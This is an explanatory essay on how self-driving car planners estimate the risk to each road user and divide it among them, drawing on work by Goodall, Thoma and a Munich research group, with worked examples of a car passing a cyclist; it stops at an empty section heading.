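# How self-driving cars minimise risk and maximise progress, and whether they understand the people affected

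## How a self-driving car chooses its path and where ethical choices enter

In a self-driving car, or automated vehicle, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, reported in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles with no human at the wheel. A part of the software called the planner scores many possible movements for the next few seconds and picks the one with the best score. People write the scoring formula in advance, or set up the training that produces it, and the formula affects how much danger each person on the road faces.

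### The planning cycle

A self-driving car plans its path repeatedly as it moves, starting each time with data from its sensors. On Waymo's cars, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) captures three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks how fast things are moving, even through heavy rain or fog. A stored high-definition map supplies the road layout. The software combines these inputs and identifies objects such as cyclists, parked vans and lane edges, each with a type, position and speed.

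The car next predicts where those objects will be, because it has to plan for their future positions as well as their current ones. A cyclist might ride straight on or swing out around a pothole, so the software estimates several possible futures and how likely each one is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that forecasts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car itself, which are planned paths with a speed at each point.

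*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes a simple way to choose a path. The software randomly samples control commands around a reference, computes where each would take the vehicle, discards every trajectory with a predicted safety violation, and scores the rest. The planner in *RACP* (2024) follows the same order and chooses the trajectory with the best score. The car carries out only the first step of that trajectory before the process starts again with new observations. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, since the end of the plan keeps moving ahead of the car. As a result, a planner usually makes many small choices rather than a single decisive one. For example, it can begin to overtake someone and drop back a moment later.

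Commercial systems keep much of this structure even where neural networks have replaced hand-written rules. *AI Alignment*, from the self-driving developer Aurora, describes a "Proposer-Ranker" design, in which the software proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and then ranks them. The learned planner at Motional, another developer, also generates and ranks trajectories, and the research system in *Driving on Registers* (2026) picks the proposal with the highest predicted score. Waymo rejects a pure end-to-end network, which would turn raw images directly into steering commands, arguing that people find it hard to see how such a network reaches a decision.

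### Objectives, weights and constraints

The objective, or cost function, is the formula that scores trajectories. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), it assigns a cost for safety, efficiency and comfort to every moment of a trajectory, adds up these costs over the planning period, and then adds a final cost for the situation the car ends up in. The final cost matters because a trajectory can be smooth for a few seconds but leave the car in a bad position, such as beside a cyclist with no room ahead.

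Stripped down, a typical objective looks like this:

cost = (w₁ × risk) + (w₂ × discomfort) − (w₃ × progress)

Risk combines the chance of a collision with the injury it would cause. Discomfort includes hard braking and sharp swerves, and progress is the distance the car gains towards its destination. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much its term counts relative to the others. If an engineer raises the weight on risk, the same car on the same road will tend to drive more cautiously.

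Gao, Müller and colleagues (2026) show in *PlannerForge* how much a planner's performance can depend on its weights. They report that people currently tune these weights by hand in testing. They built a system in which a language model edits the weights in response to a plain instruction, such as a request to give more importance to the distance from obstacles. Over a sample of 400, changing the weights alone cut collisions in simulation from 19.0% to 8.4% and raised the planner's success rate from 50.4% to 70.2%. These results are for research software on test scenarios, so they can't be used to estimate crash rates on real roads.

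A constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet to be considered at all. Weights allow enough progress to offset a little more risk, but no amount of progress can make up for breaking a constraint. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, as a backstop in case the main model proposes one that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

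Designers make a moral choice as well as a technical one when they decide whether a consideration should be a weighted term in the planner's objective or a constraint. If the gap between car and cyclist is a weighted term, a planner with a high weight on progress will narrow the gap when doing so saves time. If the designers make a minimum gap a constraint, the planner must keep it however late the passenger is. But two constraints can conflict and leave no acceptable trajectory, so the designers also need a fallback. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), the transport researcher Noah Goodall proposed that the vehicle should brake and evade when the rules conflict or do not cover the situation.

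Minimising cost and maximising reward are the same operation for a planner, with the sign of the formula reversed. Planners are designed to reduce risk and discomfort while increasing progress or, in some proposals, improving the position of whoever is worst off. This last goal is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. No system aims to maximise risk, but rewarding something else, such as a quicker pass, can increase it, and any moving car carries some risk. Goodall remarks that a car literally following an order never to injure a human might not shift into gear, because even leaving the driveway carries some risk.

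### A car behind a cyclist

When an automated car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on an ordinary two-lane road, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane, the planner can generate many trajectories, but the car has three basic options. It can stay well inside its lane and pass close to the cyclist, move out and pass near the centre line, or wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has gone by.

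Passing close puts most of the danger on the cyclist, who isn't shielded by a vehicle and may wobble. Passing near the centre line gives the cyclist more room but narrows the gap to the oncoming car, which puts more of the danger on its occupants and the automated car's passenger. Waiting avoids most of that danger but causes a delay, and a driver coming up from behind may still brake too late, or lose patience and try to overtake both the car and the bicycle.

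On almost any day all three options end with everyone unhurt, so nobody in this scene faces a life-or-death dilemma. The planner's choice affects only who would be hurt if something went wrong. The difference is tiny for a single pass, but a fleet of cars with the same software repeats the manoeuvre millions of times, and over that many passes the choice of gap changes who gets injured. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, give the similar example of a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. Moving towards the bicycle shifts risk onto the cyclist, and moving towards the truck shifts it onto the people in the car.

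In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) studied people's views on such choices by showing 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and letting them move it left or right. The middle position gave the lowest chance of any collision. When the vehicles on either side carried unequal numbers of people, participants on average placed the car closer to the one with fewer occupants, and they did much the same when they imagined themselves on board. The set-up was artificial, since every collision was assumed to kill everyone involved, and more than half of the 4,104 people who started the survey failed the comprehension questions and dropped out. Still, those who understood the task considered more than the chance of a collision when they positioned the car.

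Goodall writes in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), "Any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics." One of his examples is crossing the line to give a cyclist more room. Human drivers make that sort of choice by habit, without thinking of it as ethical. In an automated car, somebody has to make it beforehand, and Goodall points out that the programmer may have written the logic months or years before the vehicle meets the situation. The weights a designer chooses determine whether a given amount of risk to the cyclist counts the same as that amount of risk to the passenger, and how much delay justifies a slightly closer pass, even if the designer never considers these questions.

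Some designers would settle part of this scenario with a constraint on the car's actions. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an approach in which the car may not violate the duty of care it owes to other people. If someone else creates a conflict by breaching that duty, the car tries to resolve it with that person without involving third parties. Under this approach, a car should not avoid a bicycle by swerving out of its lane into a driver who was obeying the law.

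### From trolley problems to risk

The public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars began with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In Foot's version, the brakes of a trolley fail, and the driver can stay on a track where five workmen will die or steer onto another where one will. In the version for cars, software replaces the driver, and the car can hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The Moral Machine, a large survey, later collected people's answers to dilemmas of this kind.

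Goodall started from crashes too in his early papers, but he already treated their outcomes as uncertain. In one example, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can go off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right, relying on the bus to correct its course. Its software can only predict how each option would end. Goodall proposed that it weight the severity of every possible outcome by its probability, and he thought the severity figures were the morally hardest part of the calculation. In his other paper of that year, he extended the point to all driving, arguing that ethical decisions arise wherever there is risk and that driving always involves some.

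Goodall also listed four common criticisms of the trolley problem as a guide to automated cars. Critics say it offers only two options, though a real car could brake and swerve part of the way, that it fixes the outcomes in advance, and that it assumes the car has perfect knowledge of its surroundings. Many people also find its premise far-fetched. Goodall still thought the cases were useful for probing intuitions and testing proposed rules at the extremes. He worried that critics could discredit the trolley problem and believe they had also settled the ethics of automated driving. He recommended risk management as a better frame.

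Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley cases against charges of this kind, including the complaint that they will never happen. He replies that ideal gases do not exist either, yet we learn a good deal about real gases from the ideal gas law. An invented case can likewise isolate one feature of an action to show whether it matters. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake, and the crowd would die, or it could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would be obliged to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, and infers that something else matters too, such as the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

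Keeling answers the complaint about certainty by separating the two things a choice under risk needs: a probability for each possible outcome and a value for each outcome. He argues that trolley cases bear only on the values, so they help designers work out what to value but don't settle how the software should compute. He gives up on algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted action, because they assume knowledge that no car has and explicit rules that learned software doesn't use. Other critics call the question political, because citizens disagree about morality. Keeling agrees that a car's values need broad public acceptance but says this is not enough, because a society could agree on something immoral. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also supports a modest use of trolley cases. He compares them to laboratory experiments, meant to explain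 why people judge two similar cases differently.

Keeling's division fits the way planners work, because they take values from the objective and probabilities from the prediction software. But it leaves out moral questions that exist only because outcomes are uncertain, such as how far one person may expose another to small dangers to save time, and whether it matters if the same cyclists bear those dangers every day. The scene with the cyclist mostly raises questions of this kind, and a case with certain outcomes can't test anyone's judgement on them. Trolley cases can rule out a crude objective, such as one that counts only total harm, but they help much less in setting the objective's weights.

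In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) criticises the focus on trolley problems. She describes a car as making a sequence of decisions with incomplete information, each meant to bring the highest expected reward over time. Engineers could train the car on thousands of simulated trolley cases, but they would first have to tell it which answers were right, and people disagree about that. Roff would put the moral questions to the engineers who choose the objectives, because in her view the algorithms make morally important decisions without being moral agents.

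A broader criticism is that a self-driving car optimises numbers without understanding the people who have a moral stake in the result. On this view, a planner could leave a cyclist plenty of room every time and still not understand that the cyclist is a person with a claim to that room.

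## How the risk to each person is calculated

A planner choosing whether to squeeze past the cyclist, move out or wait needs to estimate the risk each option poses to each person. This estimate is usually an expected value, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) traces much the same definition through the safety standards for cars.

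*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2020) describes an early example from a Google patent. A car is stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would improve its view but carry a small risk of a crash. The inventors assign a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01% to a collision with an oncoming vehicle. Multiplying the two gives a penalty of 2, which the car weighs against the value of seeing the light.

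A single penalty like this doesn't show who would get hurt. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), much of the work on risk-based driving defines risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) instead describes a planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, that calculates a separate risk for every road user on every trajectory. Readers can follow each step of the calculation in the paper's equations.

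### From predicted paths to collision probability

The Munich planner uses a neural network to predict where each road user will go. For each future moment, the network gives a most likely position with a two-dimensional bell curve around it, so positions near the centre are more probable than those further out. The planner uses this curve to calculate the collision probability, which is the probability that the road user will overlap the space the planner's own car will occupy at that moment.

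A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose a trajectory leaves 1 metre between the side of the car and the cyclist, and the prediction of the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical error) of 0.4 metres. The cyclist would have to be 2.5 standard deviations closer to the car than predicted to touch it, and the chance of that is about 0.6%. With a gap of 1.5 metres, the chance drops to about 0.01%, which makes contact roughly seventy times less likely.

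Real vehicles also turn, and a vehicle at an angle covers a different patch of road. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the other road user's heading and speed as uncertain too. Checking every possible overlap between two rectangular vehicle outlines would take too long for a moving car, so they cover each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles. The circles extend slightly beyond the bodywork, so the method always overestimates the collision probability. They chose this because an underestimate is the worse mistake in a safety-critical system.

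Overestimating risk is prudent when a planner only has to keep each risk below a limit. But when the planner compares one person's risk with another's, overestimating the risk to one can lead it to steer the car towards the other.

### From a collision to an estimate of harm

The next step is to estimate how badly a collision would injure each person. The main input is the change in speed that a road user undergoes in the crash, written Δv. Researchers introduced this measure in the 1970s, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), and *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes it as the best one available without sophisticated crash-test equipment. For a road user A in a collision with a road user B, the Munich formula is:

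Δv of A = [mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here v_A and v_B are the two speeds and α is the angle between the directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one road user relative to the other. The fraction in front divides that speed between them according to their masses, so the lighter one undergoes most of the change in velocity.

In the passing scene, suppose the automated car weighs 1,800 kg and is doing 50 km/h when it hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding the same way at 15 km/h. The angle is zero, so the square root comes to 50 − 15 = 35 km/h. The cyclist's fraction is 1,800 ÷ 1,890, or about 95%, so the cyclist's speed rises by about 33 km/h, from 15 to 48 km/h, almost at once. The car's fraction is 90 ÷ 1,890, so its speed falls by less than 2 km/h, which the passenger feels as a jolt.

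The same formula gives a very different result for the oncoming car. If it also weighs 1,800 kg and travels at 50 km/h, the relative speed in a head-on crash is 100 km/h and each car's speed changes by 50 km/h. If it weighs only 1,200 kg, its speed changes by 60 km/h and the automated car's by 40 km/h. A crash with the oncoming car therefore endangers people in both cars, while a crash with the cyclist endangers almost only the cyclist. Accident records are consistent with this. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) leaves bicycle crashes out of its injury model for the occupants of the striking car, because such crashes almost never injure them severely.

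The formula assumes a perfectly inelastic collision, in which the two bodies move off together at one speed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the same assumption and calls it a simplification. The assumption suits a bicycle struck squarely from behind better than a handlebar clipped by a wing mirror, where the cyclist's speed may hardly change. The formula also covers only the first contact, so a light touch that knocks the cyclist under another vehicle would count as a minor crash.

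A second equation turns the change of speed into harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. Harm stays low for small changes of speed, then climbs steeply and levels off near 1. The number c₁ sets how fast it climbs, c₀ sets where the climb begins, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated these numbers from the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

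With invented values of 5 for c₀, 0.1 per km/h for c₁ and zero for c_area, the cyclist's 33 km/h change in speed gives a harm of about 0.16. If the car had slowed to 30 km/h before passing, the cyclist's speed would change by about 14 km/h and the harm would be about 0.03, so slowing by two-fifths would cut the harm by more than four-fifths.

The harm score is the probability of an injury at level 3 or above on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades people by their most severe injury, although Geisslinger and colleagues describe a score of 1 as the greatest possible harm. *Will it stop?* (2026), which tests emergency braking systems, labels level 1 minor, level 2 moderate, and level 3 and above serious or fatal. A harm score of 0.16 therefore means a 16% chance of serious injury or death, and two crashes with that score may differ greatly in how likely they are to kill. Geisslinger's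 group accepted this deliberately because they did not want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

A formula by Joksch, reproduced in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, estimates the chance that a crash between two vehicles is fatal. The chance rises with the fourth power of the change in speed, so doubling the change multiplies the chance by sixteen. For a change of 50 km/h, the formula gives just under 4%. Tolksdorf and colleagues base severity on kinetic energy and allow it to differ for each pairing of front, middle and rear impact areas. The accident data in *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* support distinguishing between impact areas, since a hit on the middle third of a car's side, where people sit, is more likely to cause severe or fatal injuries than a hit further forward or back.

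### One number for each person

The cyclist's risk at one moment is the collision probability multiplied by the harm. Here that is 0.6% × 0.16, or about 0.001. Since the harm is itself a probability, this means about a 1-in-1,000 chance that the pass leaves the cyclist seriously injured or dead. These inputs are invented and give a risk far too high for any routine pass, but the arithmetic is the same with realistic ones. Li and Okhrin (2025) also combine collision probability with the severity of harm, in the penalty they use to train a driving system by trial and error.

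The Munich planner repeats the multiplication for every moment of the trajectory. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest value over time as the overall figure, because adding the values would count one collision many times. A cyclist who has drifted into the car's path after two seconds, for example, will probably still be there a tenth of a second later.

The highest risk value ignores how long the danger lasts. A car that stays beside the cyclist for six seconds gets the same score as one that passes in two if their worst moments are equally dangerous, even though the cyclist has three times as long to wobble. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) instead accumulates risk over the whole predicted future. It uses survival analysis, a statistical method that weights the danger at each later moment by the chance that nothing has gone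 wrong before then. Longer exposure then raises the score without counting the same crash twice, but the designer has to make an assumption about how independent the danger at one moment is of the danger at the next.

One person may also face several different collisions. For these the Munich group use

combined risk = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

where each R is the risk from one possible collision. If the automated car's passenger faces a risk of 0.002 from the oncoming car and 0.001 from a car behind, the combined figure is 0.002998, very slightly less than the sum. The formula gives the chance of serious injury in at least one of the collisions, on the assumption that they are independent. On a real road they often aren't. A car that swerves away from the cyclist is more likely to meet the oncoming car, and the swerve makes one danger smaller by making the other larger.

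When checking risk against an acceptable limit, Geisslinger and colleagues apply this last formula only to the automated car, because the car has less information about the dangers other people face. A cyclist, for example, may be in as much danger from a van further back as from the car. The planner now has a risk figure for each person on each trajectory, but it still needs a rule for dividing risk between road users.

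### Averages, worst cases and the tail

Expected harm is an average over all possible outcomes, so very different risks can have the same expected harm. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision with harm 1 and a 1-in-10 chance of a collision with harm 0.01 both have an expected harm of 0.001, but other risk measures give them different values.

| Measure | 1-in-1,000 chance of harm 1 | 1-in-10 chance of harm 0.01 |
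|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0.01 |
| Collision probability | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average over the worst 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last row shows the average harm in the worst ten of 1,000 equally likely outcomes. For the first gamble, one of the ten has harm 1 and the other nine have none, so the average is 0.1. For the second, all ten have harm 0.01, so the average is 0.01. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The designer chooses what share of outcomes it covers, here the worst 1%.

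A cap on collision probability ignores how bad a collision would be. If the limit is 1%, a planner would accept a manoeuvre with a slightly lower chance of a collision that could kill someone, but reject one with a slightly higher chance of a collision that would at most cause a scrape.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, look for principles that could narrow the choice. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover whatever the robot might cost, and they treat the size of the deposit as the risk. A sensible agency, they argue, would follow six axioms:

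- If one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit is no larger.
- A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- If all costs double, so does the deposit.
- Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.
- If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the deposit for both equals that sum.
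- Robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

Expected cost, worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. Engineers often use the average cost plus a penalty for variation, which fails the first axiom. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one controller has four equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, yet it gets the higher risk score, 3.75 against 3.44, because its costs vary more. Value at risk, which is closely related to the cap on collision probability, fails the fourth axiom. It is the cost that outcomes exceed with some chosen small probability, and it doesn't measure how far they exceed it. Majumdar and Pavone show that a robot using it could accept a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion to save a hundredth of a unit elsewhere.

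The axioms rule out some poor measures of risk but leave the designer to choose between the average, the worst case and everything in between. Majumdar and Pavone find both extremes unattractive. Few passengers would be satisfied with a car that doesn't crash on average, and a car that plans only for the worst case would never set off, like Goodall's. The axioms also start from costs in money that a single owner pays. They don't determine whether injuries to several people add up in the same way, which is a moral question.

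The choice of risk measure can reverse a car's decision. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement. If the car keeps its speed, the probability that a pedestrian steps out anyway and is hit is 0.001. Wongpiromsarn measures severity as the square of the impact speed, so the severity of that collision is 225. If the car brakes gently, the severity falls to 175, but some pedestrians take the braking as an invitation to cross, and the probability of a collision rises to 0.01.

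Keeping speed looks far safer by expected severity (0.225 against 1.75 for braking), but braking looks safer by worst case (175 against 225 for keeping speed). CVaR is the average severity over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, and the safer choice depends on that share. Keeping speed looks safer over the worst 1% (22.5 against 175), while braking looks safer over the worst 0.1% (175 against 225). A designer who has already settled on CVaR can therefore reverse the car's behaviour by changing the share. The car in this example could also avoid any collision by stopping hard or moving a metre sideways, with some loss of comfort, traffic flow or lane-keeping. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no single trajectory is best under every measure.

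### Whom the car acts for

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the car acts for. She thinks today's artificial agents can't bear moral responsibility themselves, so she treats them as proxies that decide on behalf of people. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear which people they represent. The car might act for its user, who would otherwise have been driving, or for the designers and regulators who decide how large numbers of cars behave.

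In her main driving example, an automated car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside, while another car with two people in it comes up behind in the right lane. If the automated car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it kills the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The automated car's passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a planner that minimises expected deaths changes lanes.

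Thoma expects that many people, even with time to reflect, would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. She doesn't think this is irrational or immoral. People often accept a worse average outcome to avoid a bad result, for example by taking a guaranteed £100 over a 50% chance of £300. A car that acts for such a person could reasonably be cautious in the same way.

A designer has to make the same choice for every car. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in the lane leads to about 300 deaths and changing lanes to about 200. The chance that staying leads to fewer than 250 deaths is about 0.13%, slightly above Thoma's figure of less than 0.1%, and the chance that changing leads to more than 250 is about 0.7%. Caution that seems reasonable in one case leads to about a hundred more deaths over all of them. Thoma concludes that a car acting for designers or regulators should base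 its choice on the average outcome.

If cars act for their users, designers could let owners adjust the car's attitude to risk, or could choose the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This allows for people's disagreement about risk. If cars act for designers and regulators instead, fewer people die, but companies or governments take over decisions that drivers used to make, and an owner may feel responsible for a choice they would never have made. Thoma thinks that whom the car should act for may depend on the context.

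The two answers are closer in everyday driving than the example suggests. Thoma accepts that someone who often faces the same kind of gamble may also have reason to follow the average. A regular commuter passes cyclists thousands of times, so the user and the designer can agree about most passes, but they are more likely to disagree about rare and serious gambles like the lane change.

Reactions to the lane example may also reflect intuitions that have little to do with caution. Someone might stay in the lane because the people in the other car had no part in the emergency, or because swerving seems worse than carrying on. Thoma stipulates that everything else is equal, but these differences may still influence readers' intuitions. Her other example avoids this problem by having a rescue centre choose between saving one person for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving three. She expects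 many people to choose to save the one.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the 100,000 cases are independent. Good and bad luck cancel out over many cases only if one car's errors are unrelated to another's, but the cars in a fleet share software. Suppose the 0.1% figure averages two possibilities: a 90% chance that the true risk of changing lanes is 0.05%, and a 10% chance that it is 0.55% because the software misjudges the speed of cars coming up from behind. Changing lanes then leads to about 100 deaths or about 1,100, against 300 for staying. The average is still 200, but there is a one-in-ten chance that changing lanes kills far more people than staying would, and adding more cars doesn't reduce that chance.

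Majumdar and Pavone's fifth axiom covers this situation, since pooling losses that rise and fall together brings no benefit. They also mention that international banking supervisors replaced value at risk with CVaR in 2014. A banking supervisor oversees a great many separate risks but still has reason to look at the worst outcomes, because losses can occur together. Thoma's argument is strong when luck differs from car to car, but when one mistake could affect the whole fleet, the designer is in much the same position as the cautious driver, with more lives at stake.

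### What the calculation leaves out and gets wrong

The Munich model counts only injuries to people, which its designers always put ahead of property damage. Automotive safety standards also focus on injuries, although Salem and colleagues note that other stakeholders may count property as well. In the model, a crash that wrecks a courier's bicycle but only bruises the courier has a harm close to zero.

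Long-term disability also gets little attention, because the injury scale mainly reflects danger to life. *A Generic Trauma Severity Computer Method Applied to Pedestrian Collisions* (2020) links level 3, a serious injury, to a 0.8% to 2.1% risk of death. A non-life-threatening injury can fall below that level yet cause pain or a weak hand for decades. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to avoid ranking death against lifelong injury, but the scale they adopted partly does so.

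The formula does not include fear, so a pass that terrifies a cyclist without touching them counts as harmless. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that even a collision-free plan may not feel safe to the car's passengers. They also cite research in which calculated risk correlates with the risk people perceive, so a planner that lowers one will often lower the other. But crash data does not show when people give up cycling after too many close passes.

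Prediction errors also distort the risks that the calculation includes. In the earlier example, the cyclist's position had a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and the chance of contact was 0.6%. If the software has underestimated the standard deviation and the true figure is 0.5 metres, the chance is 2.3%, almost four times as high. When a cyclist has two likely paths, as at a pothole, a single bell curve centred between them describes both poorly. People also react to the car, as the pedestrians in Wongpiromsarn's example do, and a prediction made before the car has chosen its path can't include that reaction. Geisslinger and colleagues model only the uncertainty about other road users' movements and leave out errors in detecting and locating them.

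The crash data are also biased. Every car in the records had a driver, but many had no front passenger, so a hit on the passenger's side can look less dangerous than it is. The Munich group corrected for this by treating the two sides of the car as mirror images. The cyclist injury model in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) relies on injury severity recorded by police, who may miss internal injuries at the roadside. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* uses a published curve for the chance of any injury in a rear-end crash, but only up to a speed change of 85 km/h, because above that it fits poorly with the curves for worse injuries. The Munich model also leaves out age, for ethical reasons, so a frail 80-year-old gets the same harm estimate as a healthy 30-year-old in an identical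 crash.

Geisslinger and colleagues in Munich compared their risk figures with the crashes in 2,000 simulated scenarios. For road users outside the automated car, the harm in those crashes did not match the differences in calculated risk between planners. They attribute this to unavoidable inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They also warn that any bias in the model automatically carries over into the planner's ethical choices. If the injury curve for cyclists is half as high as it should be, the planner calculates half the true risk to every cyclist, and a rule for sharing risk fairly would rely on that wrong figure.

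## Rules for dividing risk among road users

A rule for dividing risk combines the risk figures for each person into one score for the trajectory. It determines whose risk the car will increase to reduce someone else's.

The Munich planner, which Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, combines four rules in one formula. An expert group advising the European Commission had recommended handling dilemmas through shared ethical principles, and the Munich group agreed that no single principle was enough.

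### The four rules of the Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues begin with total risk. If a trajectory affects n people, with risks R₁ to Rₙ, its cost under this rule is

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n

The B stands for the Bayes principle, their name for the utilitarian idea that everyone's risk counts equally and only the total matters. Dividing by n keeps scores from a crowded junction on the same scale as scores from an empty road. Within one scene n is constant, so the trajectory with the lowest average risk also has the lowest total.

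A low total can hide a very high risk to one person, so the second rule penalises inequality:

J_E = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people) ÷ (number of pairs)

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever risk is larger. This cost is zero when everyone faces the same risk.

The third rule is maximin, which the Munich group trace to the American philosopher John Rawls:

J_M = (H_max)^γ

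H_max is the greatest harm that any possible collision on the trajectory would cause, regardless of how probable that collision is, and γ is an exponent of at least 1. Geisslinger and colleagues added this rule because a likely scrape and an unlikely catastrophe can have the same risk figure.

The fourth rule concerns responsibility:

J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

Each r measures how far a person is responsible for the danger, from 0 up to, but never reaching, 1. The planner subtracts this cost, so it gives less weight to the risk of someone who helped to create it. With a weight w for each rule, the complete formula in the preprint is

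J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The planner normally adds J_risk to its penalties for discomfort and poor progress. If every trajectory breaks the acceptable-risk limit or another validity condition, it uses J_risk alone. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the first three rules to train a driving system by trial and error.

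In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) argues against relying on any one of those three rules. The total-risk rule can put all the danger on one person. It would choose a 50% chance of harm 1 to that person over a 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each of two people, because the total risk is 0.5 rather than 0.6. The equality rule can do worse. It would choose certain harm of 1 to both people over a 10% chance of harm 0.1 to just one of them, because the certain harms are equal. Maximin would accept certain harms of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other to rule out a 50% chance of harm 1 to each.

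### Two ways to pass the cyclist

The rules can also lead to different choices in an ordinary pass. The table gives invented risks for the car behind the cyclist. A risk of 9 means a 9-in-a-million chance of serious injury or death.

| Person | Passing close | Passing near the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in the automated car | 0 | 4 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 2 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 4 |

In the close pass, the car has an 18-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5. Near the centre line, that chance drops to 4 in a million, but the car has a 5-in-a-million chance of a head-on crash, with a harm of 0.8 to each of the two people in the cars.

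| Rule | Passing close | Passing near the centre line | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | 9 | 10 | Close |
| Fewest collisions | 18 in a million | 9 in a million | Centre line |
| Equality (average difference) | 6 | 1.33 | Centre line |
| Least worst individual risk | 9 | 4 | Centre line |
| Least worst harm | 0.5 | 0.8 | Close |

Passing near the centre line halves the number of collisions but slightly raises the total risk, because a head-on crash injures two people, and more severely. The difference is so small that an error in the harm model could reverse it. If the harm in a head-on crash were 0.65, the total risk of passing near the centre line would be 8.5, and the car would give the cyclist more room under the total-risk rule.

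The last two rows are easy to confuse because they can both seem to protect the worst-off. The cyclist in the close pass faces the greatest risk, and moving out towards the centre line cuts the highest individual risk from 9 to 4. But the Munich maximin rule is based on the worst injury anyone could suffer, however improbable, which here is the injury in a head-on crash. The rule therefore favours the close pass, although Geisslinger and colleagues describe it as giving priority to the worst-off, and the cyclist is left with more than twice the risk anyone would face if the car moved out.

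Maximin favours the close pass only if the software ignores collisions below some minimum probability, which somebody has to choose because the formulas don't set it. The zeros in the close pass are rounded, because the bell curve in the planner's prediction never falls to exactly zero. The oncoming car might swerve across the road, and the harm in that crash would again be about 0.8. If the software counted every possible collision, however unlikely, the two options would tie.

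Waiting behind the cyclist would lower nearly all of these numbers, at the cost of a delay.

### The exponent and the weights

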